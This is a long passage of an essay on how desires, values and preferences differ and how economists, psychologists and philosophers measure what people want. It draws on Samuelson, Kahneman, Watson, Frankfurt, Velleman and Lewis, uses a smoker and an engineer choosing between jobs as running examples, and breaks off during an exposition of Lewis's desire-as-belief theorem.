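# Values, Desires and the Measurement of What People Want

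## Two meanings of "what a person wants"

Saying that a person wants something can mean that she is inclined to choose it or that she judges it worth choosing. Usually both are true, so nobody needs to ask which is meant. But the distinction matters to economists, psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, designers of software that learns from people's choices, because they try to find out what people want and the two meanings require different evidence.

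Suppose a smoker buys a packet of cigarettes every day but judges that she should quit. An economist who inferred what she wants from a year of her receipts would put cigarettes near the top of the list. If a friend asked her over dinner what she wants, she would say she wants to stop. The economist and the friend both have the facts right, and her answer is honest.

A desire is a state that inclines a person to choose or pursue something, whether or not she judges it good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. This explains why a smoker on a ten-hour flight still desires a cigarette, though she does nothing about it, and why she tries the petrol station when the corner shop is shut. The theory has known problems. The philosopher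 Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault. Her belief makes her serve that way, though she has no desire to double-fault.

Other philosophers hold that to desire a thing is to believe it is good. Others still, including Stampe himself and Graham Oddie, hold that it is for the thing to appear good to you. The belief version doesn't easily explain the smoker's desire, at least if she sees nothing good in smoking. The appearance version explains it better, since the cigarette can look good to her while she believes it is bad, much as a stick half in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The definition above conflicts with the belief version but leaves the rest of the dispute open.

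A value is a standard by which a person judges things better or worse and thinks there are reasons to choose them. Health may be one of the smoker's values. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. The risk of lung cancer is a reason for her to quit, and the relief of the first cigarette of the morning is a weaker reason to smoke. She may judge that she should quit because the risk outweighs the relief, yet want to smoke as much as before. The philosopher Gary Watson used this possibility to argue that valuing something is more than desiring it.

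"Preference" causes the most confusion. A preference is a ranking of options, and an observer can infer it from a person's choices, statements or judgements. The smoker ranks smoking above quitting if we go by her purchases, but below it if we go by her considered judgement. What she says may depend on whether she is talking to her doctor or to a colleague on a cigarette break. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices a revealed preference, and a ranking or price that a person gives in answer to a question a stated preference. A claim that consumers "prefer" something, without specifying the kind of preference, can therefore be true in one sense and false in another.

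### How economists came to read wants off choices

Economists have mostly discussed wants under the name "utility", a word whose meaning has shifted continually, according to the encyclopedia entry *Utility*. In 1750 the Italian economist Ferdinando Galiani used it to mean a thing's capacity "to procure us felicity", which is close to ordinary usefulness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined it as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", terms he treated as equivalent.

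Bentham held that pleasure and pain set the standard for what people ought to do and also cause what they in fact do. He defined a person's interest in the same terms, so that a thing is in her interest when it tends to add to the sum of her pleasures or reduce the sum of her pains. A single quantity would therefore explain why a smoker lights up, and determine both whether she should and whether smoking is good for her. Bentham did not think people followed the standard reliably, and he called consistency "the rarest of all human qualities". By 1822 he also had doubts about the word "utility", because it pointed to pleasure and pain less clearly than "happiness" or "felicity" would have done.

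In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras, Carl Menger and other economists rebuilt their subject around individual demand, but they still treated utility as a matter of feeling. Hands's outline history of consumer choice theory, *The Road to Rationalization*, describes their concept of utility as subjective, cardinal and hedonistic. "Cardinal" means that the sizes of the numbers are meaningful, so it makes sense to say that the second cigarette of the day adds half as much pleasure as the first.

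By the early twentieth century this theory had many critics, some of whom objected that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. In the 1930s and 1940s economists such as John Hicks and Roy Allen kept the idea that people maximise utility but stopped treating utility as an amount of pleasure. Utility now represented only a person's ranking of options, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the person ranks x above y. Any numbers in the right order will do, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for cigarettes, nicotine patches and going without carry the same information as scores of 300, 20 and 1. On this "ordinal" view it is meaningless to say that the smoker gets twice as much utility from one option as from another. Economists also stopped basing judgements of welfare on comparisons of different people's utility.

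A preference ranking is still something in a person's head. Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, complained in 1938 that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he set out a theory that started from choices. Its core requirement is that choices be consistent. If a person chooses A when B is available, she should choose B only when A is not available. Suppose a shopper buys a basket of goods x at prices p, although another basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x). For her choices to be consistent, x must cost more than y at any prices p′ at which she buys y (p′·x > p′·y). Textbooks call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

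The smoker can easily satisfy the axiom. Every day she can afford either cigarettes or patches and buys cigarettes, and she would buy patches only if the shop ran out of cigarettes. A steady addiction satisfies the axiom as well as a considered taste does, because the axiom requires only that her choices be consistent with one another, not that she endorse them.

Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed Samuelson's work from 1936 to 1940 and concluded that he advocated the ordinal approach to utility from about the middle of 1938, so it is misleading to portray the young Samuelson as determined to rid economics of utility. Samuelson also wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. Inferring her welfare from her purchases requires assuming that what she chooses is better for her. This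 assumption looks harmless for most shopping, but the smoker would reject it in her own case.

The word "utility" added to the confusion. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern reused it for the numbers that represent a person's choices among gambles. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What's in a Name* recounts that Morgenstern saw the drawback, because the word suggested a nonexistent link to earlier economic research, but could not think of a better one. Samuelson and William Baumol then misread the book as claiming that economists could measure the old kind of utility after all.

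### Four things that "utility" can mean

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) tried to restore the older meaning alongside the newer one, and their terms are now the standard way to distinguish the meanings. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or displeasure an outcome brings. Remembered utility is a person's overall evaluation of a past experience. Predicted utility is the experienced utility a person expects from an outcome.

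They illustrate the gap between decision and experienced utility with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. His decision utilities are therefore equal, although his experienced utilities are very different. The case is invented and extreme, and it shows only that the two kinds of utility can differ. Evidence that they do differ in people with ordinary memories has to come from experiments, such as one in which participants twice held a hand in painfully cold water and many chose to repeat the longer immersion.

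Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility, according to Kahneman and colleagues. The first was that nobody can observe or measure it. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the loudness of a noise is just as private as pleasure, yet researchers have measured felt loudness for decades and found that it varies with the physical stimulus in much the same way from person to person. The second reason was that choices already contain all the information, since rational people who want the most pleasure will get it. This argument holds only if people have that aim and are good at achieving it. The man with the toasters fails the second condition. The smoker could fail either, and we could not tell which from a record of her purchases.

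None of the four utilities is a value. The smoker might enjoy every cigarette, remember it fondly, predict the pleasure correctly and keep buying more, yet still judge that she should quit. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by explicitly limiting their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already identified pleasure as a relevant criterion.

### The desired and the desirable

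Social scientists outside economics drew a similar distinction in different terms. In 1951 the Harvard anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable, held by an individual or characteristic of a group, that influences which means and ends of action people choose. By "the desirable" he meant what people feel or think it is proper to want, rather than what they merely want. On this account, a man who just likes spinach better than broccoli has a preference, which becomes a value if he defends his choice by citing the vitamins.

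Others disagreed, and the Union of International Associations' *Encyclopedia of World Problems* lists Kluckhohn's definition among several rivals. The sociologist George Lundberg held that a thing is a value if people act to keep it or get more of it. For measurement, Stuart Dodd defined values as "what the respondent says he wants". Cigarettes are a value for the smoker under Lundberg's definition, while under Dodd's her values depend on what she tells an interviewer. Only Kluckhohn's depends on what she thinks it right to want, so it comes closest to the sense of "value" set out above.

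It is also the hardest of the three to apply. In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization* (1958), Kluckhohn wrote that needs and drives push people, who are also "pulled by conceptions of the right, the good, the desirable". He thought researchers could study these conceptions by listening to what people say and leave out, watching what they do, and using long interviews and indirect tests for what they cannot or will not put into words. He thought a person's stated standards were comparatively easy to establish, and that it was harder, but feasible, to describe the patterns in her conduct that come from her conceptions of the desirable. This is difficult in the smoker's case because her daily conduct follows a pattern that conflicts with her conception of the desirable.

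Later psychologists turned the idea into questionnaires. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) summarises the theory of Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 defined values as enduring beliefs that some way of behaving or some end state is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. He thought that everyone shares the same 36 values but ranks them differently. Eighteen are ends, such as self-respect, and 18 are ways of behaving, such as courage. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Shalom Schwartz (2023) lists six features that most theorists attribute to values. One is that values "serve as standards or criteria", meaning that people judge actions or policies good or bad by whether they help or hinder what those people cherish.

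Two of Schwartz's other points make values and desires harder to separate. He holds that values carry feeling and guide action, so they can motivate a person as desires do. The smoker's concern for her health may be what gets her through a week without cigarettes. His list of ten basic values also includes pleasure, as hedonism, while self-discipline falls under conformity. If the smoker values enjoying life, her own values give her some reason to smoke, and part of her conflict is between two values. Her judgement that she should quit is then the result of weighing them. Her case also involves a conflict between value and desire because she still buys cigarettes after reaching that judgement.

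### Three separate questions

What moves a person, what she judges good, and what is good for her are different things, and a measure of one need not measure the others. The smoker judges that she should quit, and quitting would very likely do her good, but a person's judgement can also be wrong about her welfare. A woman who took up smoking in 1930, before doctors had established the danger, might have bought cigarettes daily and judged them a harmless pleasure. Her choices would then have matched her judgement while the cigarettes damaged her lungs.

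Researchers often want to infer one answer from another, which they can do if they add a premise. To infer what a person judges good from what she chooses, they must assume that she chooses what she judges best. Inferring her welfare from her judgement requires assuming that she knows enough about what is good for her, and inferring it from her pleasure requires assuming that pleasure is what counts in the case at hand. All of these premises are probably close to true when somebody chooses between two loaves of bread, which is one reason choices are useful evidence about ordinary shopping. The premises need separate support when habit, ignorance or temptation affects the choice, and more data of the same kind will not provide it. Another year of the smoker's receipts would make it easier to predict what she will buy next week, but would not show whether she thinks she should buy it.

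## Arguments that valuing is more than desiring

*Free Agency* (Watson 1975, *The Journal of Philosophy*) rejects two views that deny a difference between valuing and desiring. The first is that valuing is a kind of desiring, perhaps a desire to have certain desires. The second is that desiring already involves a favourable evaluation, so that nobody wants a thing in which they see no good at all.

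Watson was writing about freedom rather than measurement. On a familiar view, a person is free to the extent that he can get what he wants. A kleptomaniac who steals a scarf does so intentionally, because he wants to, and since he did it, he was evidently able to. The view therefore implies that he is as free as a shopper who pays, which few people believe. Watson answered that the thief acts on his strongest desire but doesn't get what he most wants.

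### Wanting most and valuing most

This would be a contradiction only if "what he most wants" had to mean the desire he ends up acting on. The phrase can also mean what he ranks highest in worth. Watson calls the first measure of strength perhaps trivial, because "he did it because he wanted it most" would then be true of every act and explain none of them.

To explain the ranking, he uses decision theory to contrast Hume with Plato. In the standard model, a person gives each possible outcome o a value V(o). The expected desirability of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes, of P(o, given a) × V(o), and a rational person takes the action with the highest total. On Hume's view, reason estimates the probabilities and calculates the totals but does not determine V. On Plato's view, reason also determines V, because it is the part of the mind that judges what is good. Judging something good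 is also a way of wanting it, so on this view reason alone can move a person to act. Appetites and passions can also move him, whatever he judges to be good.

A person's desires can then depart from his values in two ways. First, he may want something he doesn't value at all. Watson's examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing humiliatingly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson claims that the player assigns the injury no positive V at all, not even a small one that the prospect of prison outweighs. Second, and more commonly, a person values both options, but the strengths of his desires don't match the values. The smoker, for example, values the relief of the morning's first cigarette but values protecting her lungs more.

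Watson argues that the total mismatch can occur with lasting, easily explained desires as well as with strange, momentary impulses. He compares two men who both abstain from sex. One has concluded that celibacy would be the most fulfilling life for him. He counted the value of sex in deciding, and he regards going without it as a loss, though a small one beside what he gains. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. He gives them no weight in deciding how to live and doesn't think he loses anything by abstaining. A researcher who recorded how each man behaved, or even how badly he wanted sex, could get identical results for both.

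Watson concedes that such cases may be rare. Even the man who fears the devil might admit that sex would be pleasant, and pleasure seems to be worth something, though Watson isn't sure that it always is. An unsatisfied desire can also be distressing, which is a reason to get rid of the desire, but a cold shower might do that as well as sex. Someone who values a thing wants the thing itself, and would not be content to stop wanting it.

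### Where a want comes from

According to Watson, whether a want is a value depends on its source, meaning why the person has it and how it fits with his other ends. A man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished, or because he enjoys eating, and he wants the same thing each time. Wants therefore cannot be sorted by their objects, with health and honesty on one side and cigarettes and revenge on the other. A list of things people want is not enough to identify their values, since the same item can be a value for one respondent and a craving for the next.

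Wants that come from upbringing can persist whatever a person judges, as bodily appetites do. Watson imagines a man who grew up thinking that people should avoid divorce in all cases. The man now sees no justification for staying married, but he is still averse to divorce. People with attitudes of this kind often feel guilty when they go against them, and say things like "divorce is wicked". Watson denies that the man values staying married, because his present judgement doesn't support the aversion, but a survey would very likely record staying married as one of his values.

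Valuing can differ from desiring even if people don't look down on their appetites. Most of us value eating partly for the pleasure, and it would give little pleasure if we never got hungry. Most people would also feel uneasy about living on tasteless capsules and never feeling hungry, because they value having the appetite as well as satisfying it.

Watson admits that it is hard to say anything non-trivial about what valuing is. To value something is partly to want it, at least in the right circumstances, so behaviour alone won't easily separate the two. He proposes that a person's values are the principles and ends he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as defining "the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". Together with his factual beliefs, these values lead him to judgements about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls these values the person's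 valuational system, and whatever actually moves him to act his motivational system. The two systems must overlap a good deal. The kleptomaniac is unfree because his thefts come from motives more or less independent of his values.

In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Piper objects to the word "defensible" because calling an end defensible does not make it so. The definition allows a person to count an evening spent howling at the moon as part of a defensible life. Piper is looking for standards with rational authority, and the definition doesn't supply them. But finding out what people value doesn't require such standards. Someone who would defend his howling in a cool moment has a silly value, but it is his own, and it differs from an urge to howl that he would disown.

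### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that valuing and desiring differ in level. People want things, and they also want to have or lack particular desires. Frankfurt emphasized second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A smoker has a second-order volition if she wants a cigarette, wants to quit, and wants the desire to quit to prevail. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. His proposal explains why the smoker sides with one of her desires against the other, using only desires.

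Watson objects to explaining this with desires alone. The wish that quitting should win is another desire, so it adds a contender to the conflict without explaining why it should count as her own view. She might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, in which case she is a wanton one level up, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this either arbitrary or an admission that the commitment is what makes the desire her own, in which case the levels are unnecessary.

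He also thinks Frankfurt gets the usual order of deliberation backwards. Suppose a hospital abroad offers a job to a nurse who may not have wanted to emigrate before. She will normally ask whether going is worth it, not which of her desires she would like to act on. If she decides to go, she will want her new wish to prevail over her homesickness. That is a second-order volition, but she has it because she judged the move worthwhile.

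Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, built a theory of value on second-order desire. He did not want to equate desires with beliefs about the good, having published a theorem against one version of that idea the year before. He defined values as exactly those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This definition needs an account of valuing, and Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. The theory has the advantage of fitting the smoker who desires cigarettes but wishes she didn't, and who wishes she were keener on going without. It also explains how people can admire exercise and never take any, because a person can want to want something without yet wanting it. The reference to ideal conditions allows for mistakes, since what people value today may not be what they would value in better conditions.

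One of Frankfurt's own cases is a problem for the account. A man who is curious about addiction might want to crave heroin, just to know what craving is like, without wanting to act on it. He desires to desire heroin, but it would be odd to say that he values it. A defender can answer that a second-order desire counts as valuing only if it isn't a mere means to something else, such as satisfying curiosity. That rules out the curious man, but not someone whose parents shamed him out of idleness. He can't help wishing that he wanted to work at weekends, though when he thinks about it calmly he sees nothing good about weekend work. His wish isn't a means to anything, yet it has as little to do with his judgement as the other man's aversion to divorce.

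In the same symposium, Smith (1989) connected judgement and desire more loosely. He held that a person is irrational if she believes an action is desirable but has no desire to do it. On this view, a person can still have the belief without the desire, which is all that Watson's distinction requires.

### The man who turns on radios

In 1993, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this disposition is not a mere reflex, since he would go into a room if he believed there were radios in it and stay out if he believed they would explode.

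Quinn thought that the man's disposition to turn on radios gives him no reason at all to do so. It may help explain why he does it, but "it does not make the act sensible". Smithies and Weiss agree, arguing that a person has a reason, in the sense that bears on whether he acts rationally, only if it is rational for him to believe on reflection that he has it. However long the radio man reflects, he will find that he doesn't enjoy turning on radios and that nobody benefits from it. He would discover the disposition only by noticing that he keeps turning them on, which doesn't count in favour of doing it.

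This is awkward for the most widely held theory of desire, which defines desire only by what a person is disposed to do. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this motivational view the main dogma about desire, and note that standard accounts of decision-making in philosophy and economics build on it. The radio man has the dispositions the view requires. His choices could pass any test of consistency, and an economist could write down a utility function for him in which a radio that is on scores higher than one that is off. Smithies and Weiss conclude that he has no desire to turn on radios, because a real desire would give him a reason to do so. One could equally say that he has a desire that gives him no reason. Watson could accept that, since he denies that wanting to do something gives a person a reason to do it.

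Smithies and Weiss think the radio man lacks feeling. On their account, a desire gives a person a reason because it disposes him to feel attracted to its object, whether or not he judges the object worthwhile. They require only the disposition, so someone can want to buy milk on the way home while feeling nothing much about milk. The squash player presumably does feel attracted to the idea of swinging the racquet at his opponent, so on their account he would seem to have at least some reason to do it. Watson, by contrast, holds that the player himself places no positive value on the blow. If we share Quinn's reaction, then a mere tendency to choose something is not a reason to choose it, but it's still unclear whether a feeling or an evaluation is missing.

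### Whether everything we want looks good to us

Another diagnosis is that the radio man baffles us because he sees nothing good in what he does. If we learned that he liked the hum of an old set warming up, we would think him an ordinary eccentric. Philosophers call the general doctrine the guise of the good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, formulates it as the claim that a person thinks everything he desires or pursues is in some way good. Aquinas held a version of it about intentional action, and Donald Davidson said that this version had "an air of self-evidence", as Platts reports in *The Object of Desire*.

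Davidson also argued from the way desires justify actions. Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. If we set out his reasoning as "adding sage will improve the taste" and "I improve the taste", nothing interesting follows. He needs the premise that improving the taste is desirable. So if desires justify actions as premises justify conclusions, it seems they must be evaluations. *The Guise of the Good* (Velleman 1992) sets out this argument in order to reject it. Velleman thinks the argument is appealing because we want to merge an account of what caused an action with an account of the agent's reason for it.

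The squash player is an obvious problem for the doctrine. *Desires, Values and Norms*, a later paper on a neighbouring view, defines the doctrine so that the blow need only seem good to the player at that moment, even if he believes on reflection that it would be bad. In the same way, a stick in water can look bent to someone who believes it is straight. This is a fair answer, but the seeming has to be more than the pull of the desire under another name. We can check this with the stick, because a person can say which way it seems to bend without feeling any urge to act. If the player can say what looks good about the blow (perhaps that it would wipe the smile off his opponent's face), the claim that it seemed good to him has some content. If he can report only that he badly wanted to do it, calling the blow apparently good adds nothing, and Watson could agree.

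Defenders can also narrow the doctrine. A sleeping woman may still want her daughter to pass her exams, though nothing seems good to her at the time. *Desires, Values and Norms* answers an objection of this kind, from Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, by limiting the doctrine to desires that are active at the time. Small children are a harder case because, as Velleman points out, they want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar puzzle about rats, which seem to want to get away from cats but presumably don't represent anything as good. Even if people perceive goodness the way they recognise a face, it would be surprising if rats perceived it.

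Some philosophers keep the general idea but replace "good" with another term. *Desires, Values and Norms* follows the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong in choosing "ought", so that what we desire appears to us as something that ought to be. The argument is that p ought to be the case exactly when not-p is forbidden, whereas something can be good without its absence being bad. Desire works like "ought", because to want the train to be on time is to be averse to its not being on time. Emotions are more like "good", since someone can be delighted by an unexpected present without being unhappy on the days when none arrives. Gregory considers another replacement, on which we desire to act only in ways that we believe we have reason to act.

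*Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (Boswell 2018) describes a case that suggests why the choice between "ought" and "good" might matter. Late one night, a man named Dave knelt in the street in front of an approaching car because it occurred to him that this was what he should do and it "seemed to make perfect sense". The car stopped in time, but when the driver demanded an explanation, Dave had none. If we take his account at face value, he had a sense of what he should do but could not name anything good about it, so "ought" fits the case better than "good".

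### Silliness, Satan and despair

Chislenko, in *Intention and Normative Belief*, credits the guise of the good with a generous view of human nature but asks whether it is hopelessly naive, given how perverse and self-destructive people can be. Velleman is sure that the view makes people out to be too earnest. He cites Michael Stocker's point that we often desire things we think worthless or even bad, and desire them under that description. People in a silly mood want to do things they think have no particular value, and people in a self-destructive mood want what they think will harm them.

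Velleman explains this by comparing desire with belief. To believe something is to regard it as true, and to desire something is to regard it as to be made true. But there are other ways of regarding something as true. A man can assume for the sake of argument that he is five inches taller than he is, but he can't believe it, because belief aims at getting the truth right. Velleman sees no sign that desire aims at getting the good right in the same way. He suggests that desire aims at the attainable, since we can't desire something we think is impossible or already achieved. In that case, a desire is no better a guide to what is good than a fantasy is to what is true, which would explain why people can desire what they think is bad.

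One of Velleman's examples is Milton's Satan, who responds to defeat with "Evil be thou my Good". Elizabeth Anscombe tried to make sense of this by asking what Satan thinks is good about evil. She suggested he could answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. Velleman objects that this Satan still loves liberty and glory, and calls him "rather sappy". On Velleman's reading, Satan desires what he rightly thinks is unworthy of approval.

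Velleman uses the case of despair to extend the argument from desires to reasons. Someone who has suffered a profound disappointment draws the curtains, refuses all invitations and smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better. If smashing plates seemed good for a person in his condition, he would avoid it, because he has given up doing things that are good for him. But smashing them makes sense to him in light of his despair, and Velleman counts that as acting for a reason.

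A defender of the guise of the good will suspect that the description leaves something out, for instance that the smashing seems honest to him. Velleman answers that the man would then have found a silver lining, which nobody truly acting out of despair does. More examples seem unlikely to settle the matter, since each side can redescribe what the other side's characters see in their actions. Yao (2017), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, takes a middle position, accepting that there are limits on how human beings can see the things they desire but denying that we always desire the apparently good. Bernard Williams objected more simply that it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking it good. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, reconstructs Williams's argument and rejects two types of reply to it.

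The distinction between values and desires depends less on this dispute than one might expect. According to the guise of the good, a person sees some good in whatever she desires. She can still desire something without thinking it best, and the strength of her desire need not match the good she sees. A smoker, for example, can see some good in a cigarette and still judge that she should quit. So even if the doctrine is true without exception, it rules out only cases like Watson's mother and squash player, who are supposed to see no good at all in what they desire. The version that says desired things only appear good doesn't rule out even those, since the player can judge the blow worthless while it appeals to him.

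### Doing wholeheartedly what one does not judge best

In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that his earlier account of valuing had been too rationalistic and had conflated valuing with judging good. A person can judge something good without caring about it. He can also wholeheartedly pursue something that he doesn't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling, without feeling that an alien urge has taken him over.

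A man of fifty rides a motorcycle too fast on empty roads. When calm, he would say that with two children at home he ought to sell it, but also that he loves it and has no intention of selling. By the 1975 account, he acts against his all-things-considered judgement every time he takes it out, and so he looks less than free, rather like the kleptomaniac. That seems wrong. He probably does value the riding, only less than safety, but this doesn't rescue the account, because he is fully behind the option that he ranks lower. Pugmire (1994) raises the general puzzle of how the consideration a person esteems best can fail to win while he continues to esteem it best.

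The motorcyclist is another case in which judgement and desire differ, so the concession is compatible with the claim that they can. But it undermines the assumption that whenever the two conflict, the judgement shows what the person really wants. If somebody asked the motorcyclist what would be best and acted on his answer, they would take away his motorcycle. He would not be grateful for this, though the kleptomaniac might be grateful for the same kind of help. To tell the two men apart, we have to ask both what each judges best and whether he minds acting otherwise.

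### What the examples leave to psychology

Most of these characters are invented. An invented case can refute the claim that two things are always the same if readers find the case possible, and the squash player is a fairly good counterexample to the claim that to desire something is to believe it good. But his case can't show how many purchases or cigarettes go against the buyer's judgement. Watson guessed that people seldom want what they see no value in at all. Nobody can work out by reflection alone how often the strength of an ordinary desire fails to match the value a person puts on its object.

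The claim that motivation has independent sources is also partly a claim about how minds work. If the sources are independent, it should be possible to change what a person pursues without changing what he judges good. Experiments on wanting without liking bear on a related separation, between wanting something and liking it. Whether a person who acts against his judgement could have stopped himself is a further question. Watson says in a footnote that his distinction is not enough to separate weakness of will from compulsion, and that separating them would require examining carefully what we mean by the strength of a desire.

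Applying Watson's definition also requires knowing when a person is in a cool moment. Watson notes that a desire can colour a person's evaluations, so that he calls the thing worthwhile only while he wants it. Drink and drugs can have a similar effect. The smoker may therefore give one answer two hours after her last cigarette and another just after lunch, and she may be sincere both times. Choosing between her answers requires evidence about which conditions distort judgement and by how much.

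The smoker's behaviour is also evidence of what she values. Watson himself says that if a person were never inclined to act on an alleged value, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against his having it. If the smoker had said for twenty years that she should quit, but had never put off a cigarette, looked at a packet of patches or felt a pang about smoking, we would have good reason to doubt that she valued her health, however calmly she spoke.

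## Whether desires can answer correctly to reasons

Many philosophers think desires can be mistaken. They hold that a person's goals and values give her reasons, and that her preferences can respond to those reasons well or badly. If a desire is only a tendency to choose, however, it makes no sense to call it mistaken.

T. M. Scanlon published a version of this view in 1998, holding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the desires that motivate us are judgements about what we have reason to do. He also described desires that work by directing attention. A driver desires a new car in this sense if the thought of one keeps coming to her in a favourable light, so that she keeps noticing the rattle in her old one. If the rattle turns out to be a coin in the door, her desire has responded to something that is no reason to replace the car. The description may be too narrow,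 since a football fan who wants Ohio State to win also keeps noticing news about the game, which is no reason for the team to win.

Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz shared Scanlon's view that reasons come from facts about the things we want, not from our wanting them. On this view, a goal gives a person reasons because it is worth having, and she can be wrong about whether it is.

### Three ways to prefer the wrong job

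An engineer has job offers from a city council and a consultancy. The table below shows the weight she gives each of her three goals when she thinks calmly, and each job's score out of ten on each goal. We assume for now that the weights and scores are right.

| Goal | Weight | Council | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings with her children | 0.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Interesting work | 0.3 | 5 | 7 |
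| Pay | 0.2 | 4 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.3 | 5.4 |

The council's total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.3, so she has more reason to take the council job, but she prefers the consultancy.

She may have a false belief. If a recruiter told her that the consultants go home at five, she might score the consultancy 6 for evenings when the correct score is 3. Its total would then be 6.9, and she would be responding sensibly to what she believes by preferring it. To correct the mistake, she needs only to learn the real hours.

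She may instead have all the facts right but weigh them wrongly. With the salary figures in front of her, she gives pay a weight of 0.5 and evenings only 0.2. The council then scores 5.1 and the consultancy 7.2. Telling her about the hours would not help, because she already knows them.

Or she may accept the table as it stands and still feel drawn to the consultancy. When she was sixteen, a teacher told her that she would never work anywhere like that. She stopped caring what he thought long ago and sees nothing to gain by proving him wrong, but the pull remains. If it has the force of one extra point, the consultancy wins by 6.4 to 6.3. The pull resembles the aversion to divorce in Watson's example, which persisted after the man changed his mind. Such a pull is easy to confuse with a goal that the table has left out. If she said on reflection that she wanted to work on bridges people have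 heard of, the table would need a fourth row, and her preference for the consultancy might be correct.

The arithmetic is simplified because it assumes that evenings trade against pay at a fixed rate. Raz argued that worthwhile options are often incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. But the three errors don't depend on the arithmetic, since someone who refused to put a numerical value on her children's bedtimes could still be wrong about the hours.

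### What a Humean can call an error

The main opposition comes from followers of Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, Lewis (1999) takes Hume to mean that our actions serve, or ought to serve, our desires according to our beliefs. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu also claims that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include another desire. On his view, hearing about the hours can put the engineer off the consultancy only because she already wants her evenings free.

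These are claims about what moves people. Many Humeans also say that reasons themselves depend on desires, so that the engineer's evenings count in favour of the council job only because she wants them. They can still recognise the false belief as an error, because she wants the consultancy as a means to things it won't provide.

Humeans have a harder time explaining the misplaced weight. If the engineer gives pay a weight of 0.5 while the salary figures are influencing her but 0.2 the rest of the time, a Humean can say that she has lost track of what she wants overall. If she would give it 0.5 even on her calmest day, a Humean has nothing to correct, though Scanlon or Parfit could still say that she cares too much about money.

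On a simple Humean theory, the pull is not an error either, because it is another desire and so gives the engineer another reason. *The Primacy of the Passions* proposes a more elaborate theory, in which value consists in the order that reflection and deliberation impose on desire. If her reflection leaves no place for impressing her old teacher, then on this theory the pull conflicts with her values. But she has still built this standard from her own desires, and an engineer whose reflection did find a place for the teacher would be making no mistake. An economist who wanted to correct errors in her preference would therefore have to take a side in this dispute, unless the only error was about the hours.

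Examples of people acting on their judgement don't refute the Humean. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend, while Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean says that this belief moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which brought no warmth or pleasure but still moved you. A Humean can say this about any action, so the reply is safe but not very informative, though Lewis also has a second argument, which is a proof.

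### Lewis's theorem

Suppose the anti-Humean is right that a rational person's desires follow her beliefs about what is good. The simplest way to state this in numbers is that she desires a thing exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. For any proposition A, such as "the council gives her the job", let Å (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A's being true would be good. Let C(A) be her credence in A, meaning how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1. Let V(A) be how strongly she desires that A be true. Decision theorists call V a value function, but it measures desire and not value in the sense used so far. The desire-as-belief thesis is then

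V(A) = C(Å).

This version treats goodness as all or nothing and puts V on the same scale from 0 to 1. Lewis also extended the proof to degrees of goodness.

The proof uses evidential decision theory, in the form that Richard Jeffrey gave it. On this theory V(A) is an average over the ways in which A might come true, each weighted by how probable it is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ V(A and Eᵢ) × C(Eᵢ | A),

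where the Eᵢ are alternatives of which exactly one is true, and C(Eᵢ | A) is the credence in Eᵢ given A. The average covers only cases in which A is true. The theory also says how to respond to evidence, which is to rule out whatever the evidence excludes and scale up the rest in proportion.

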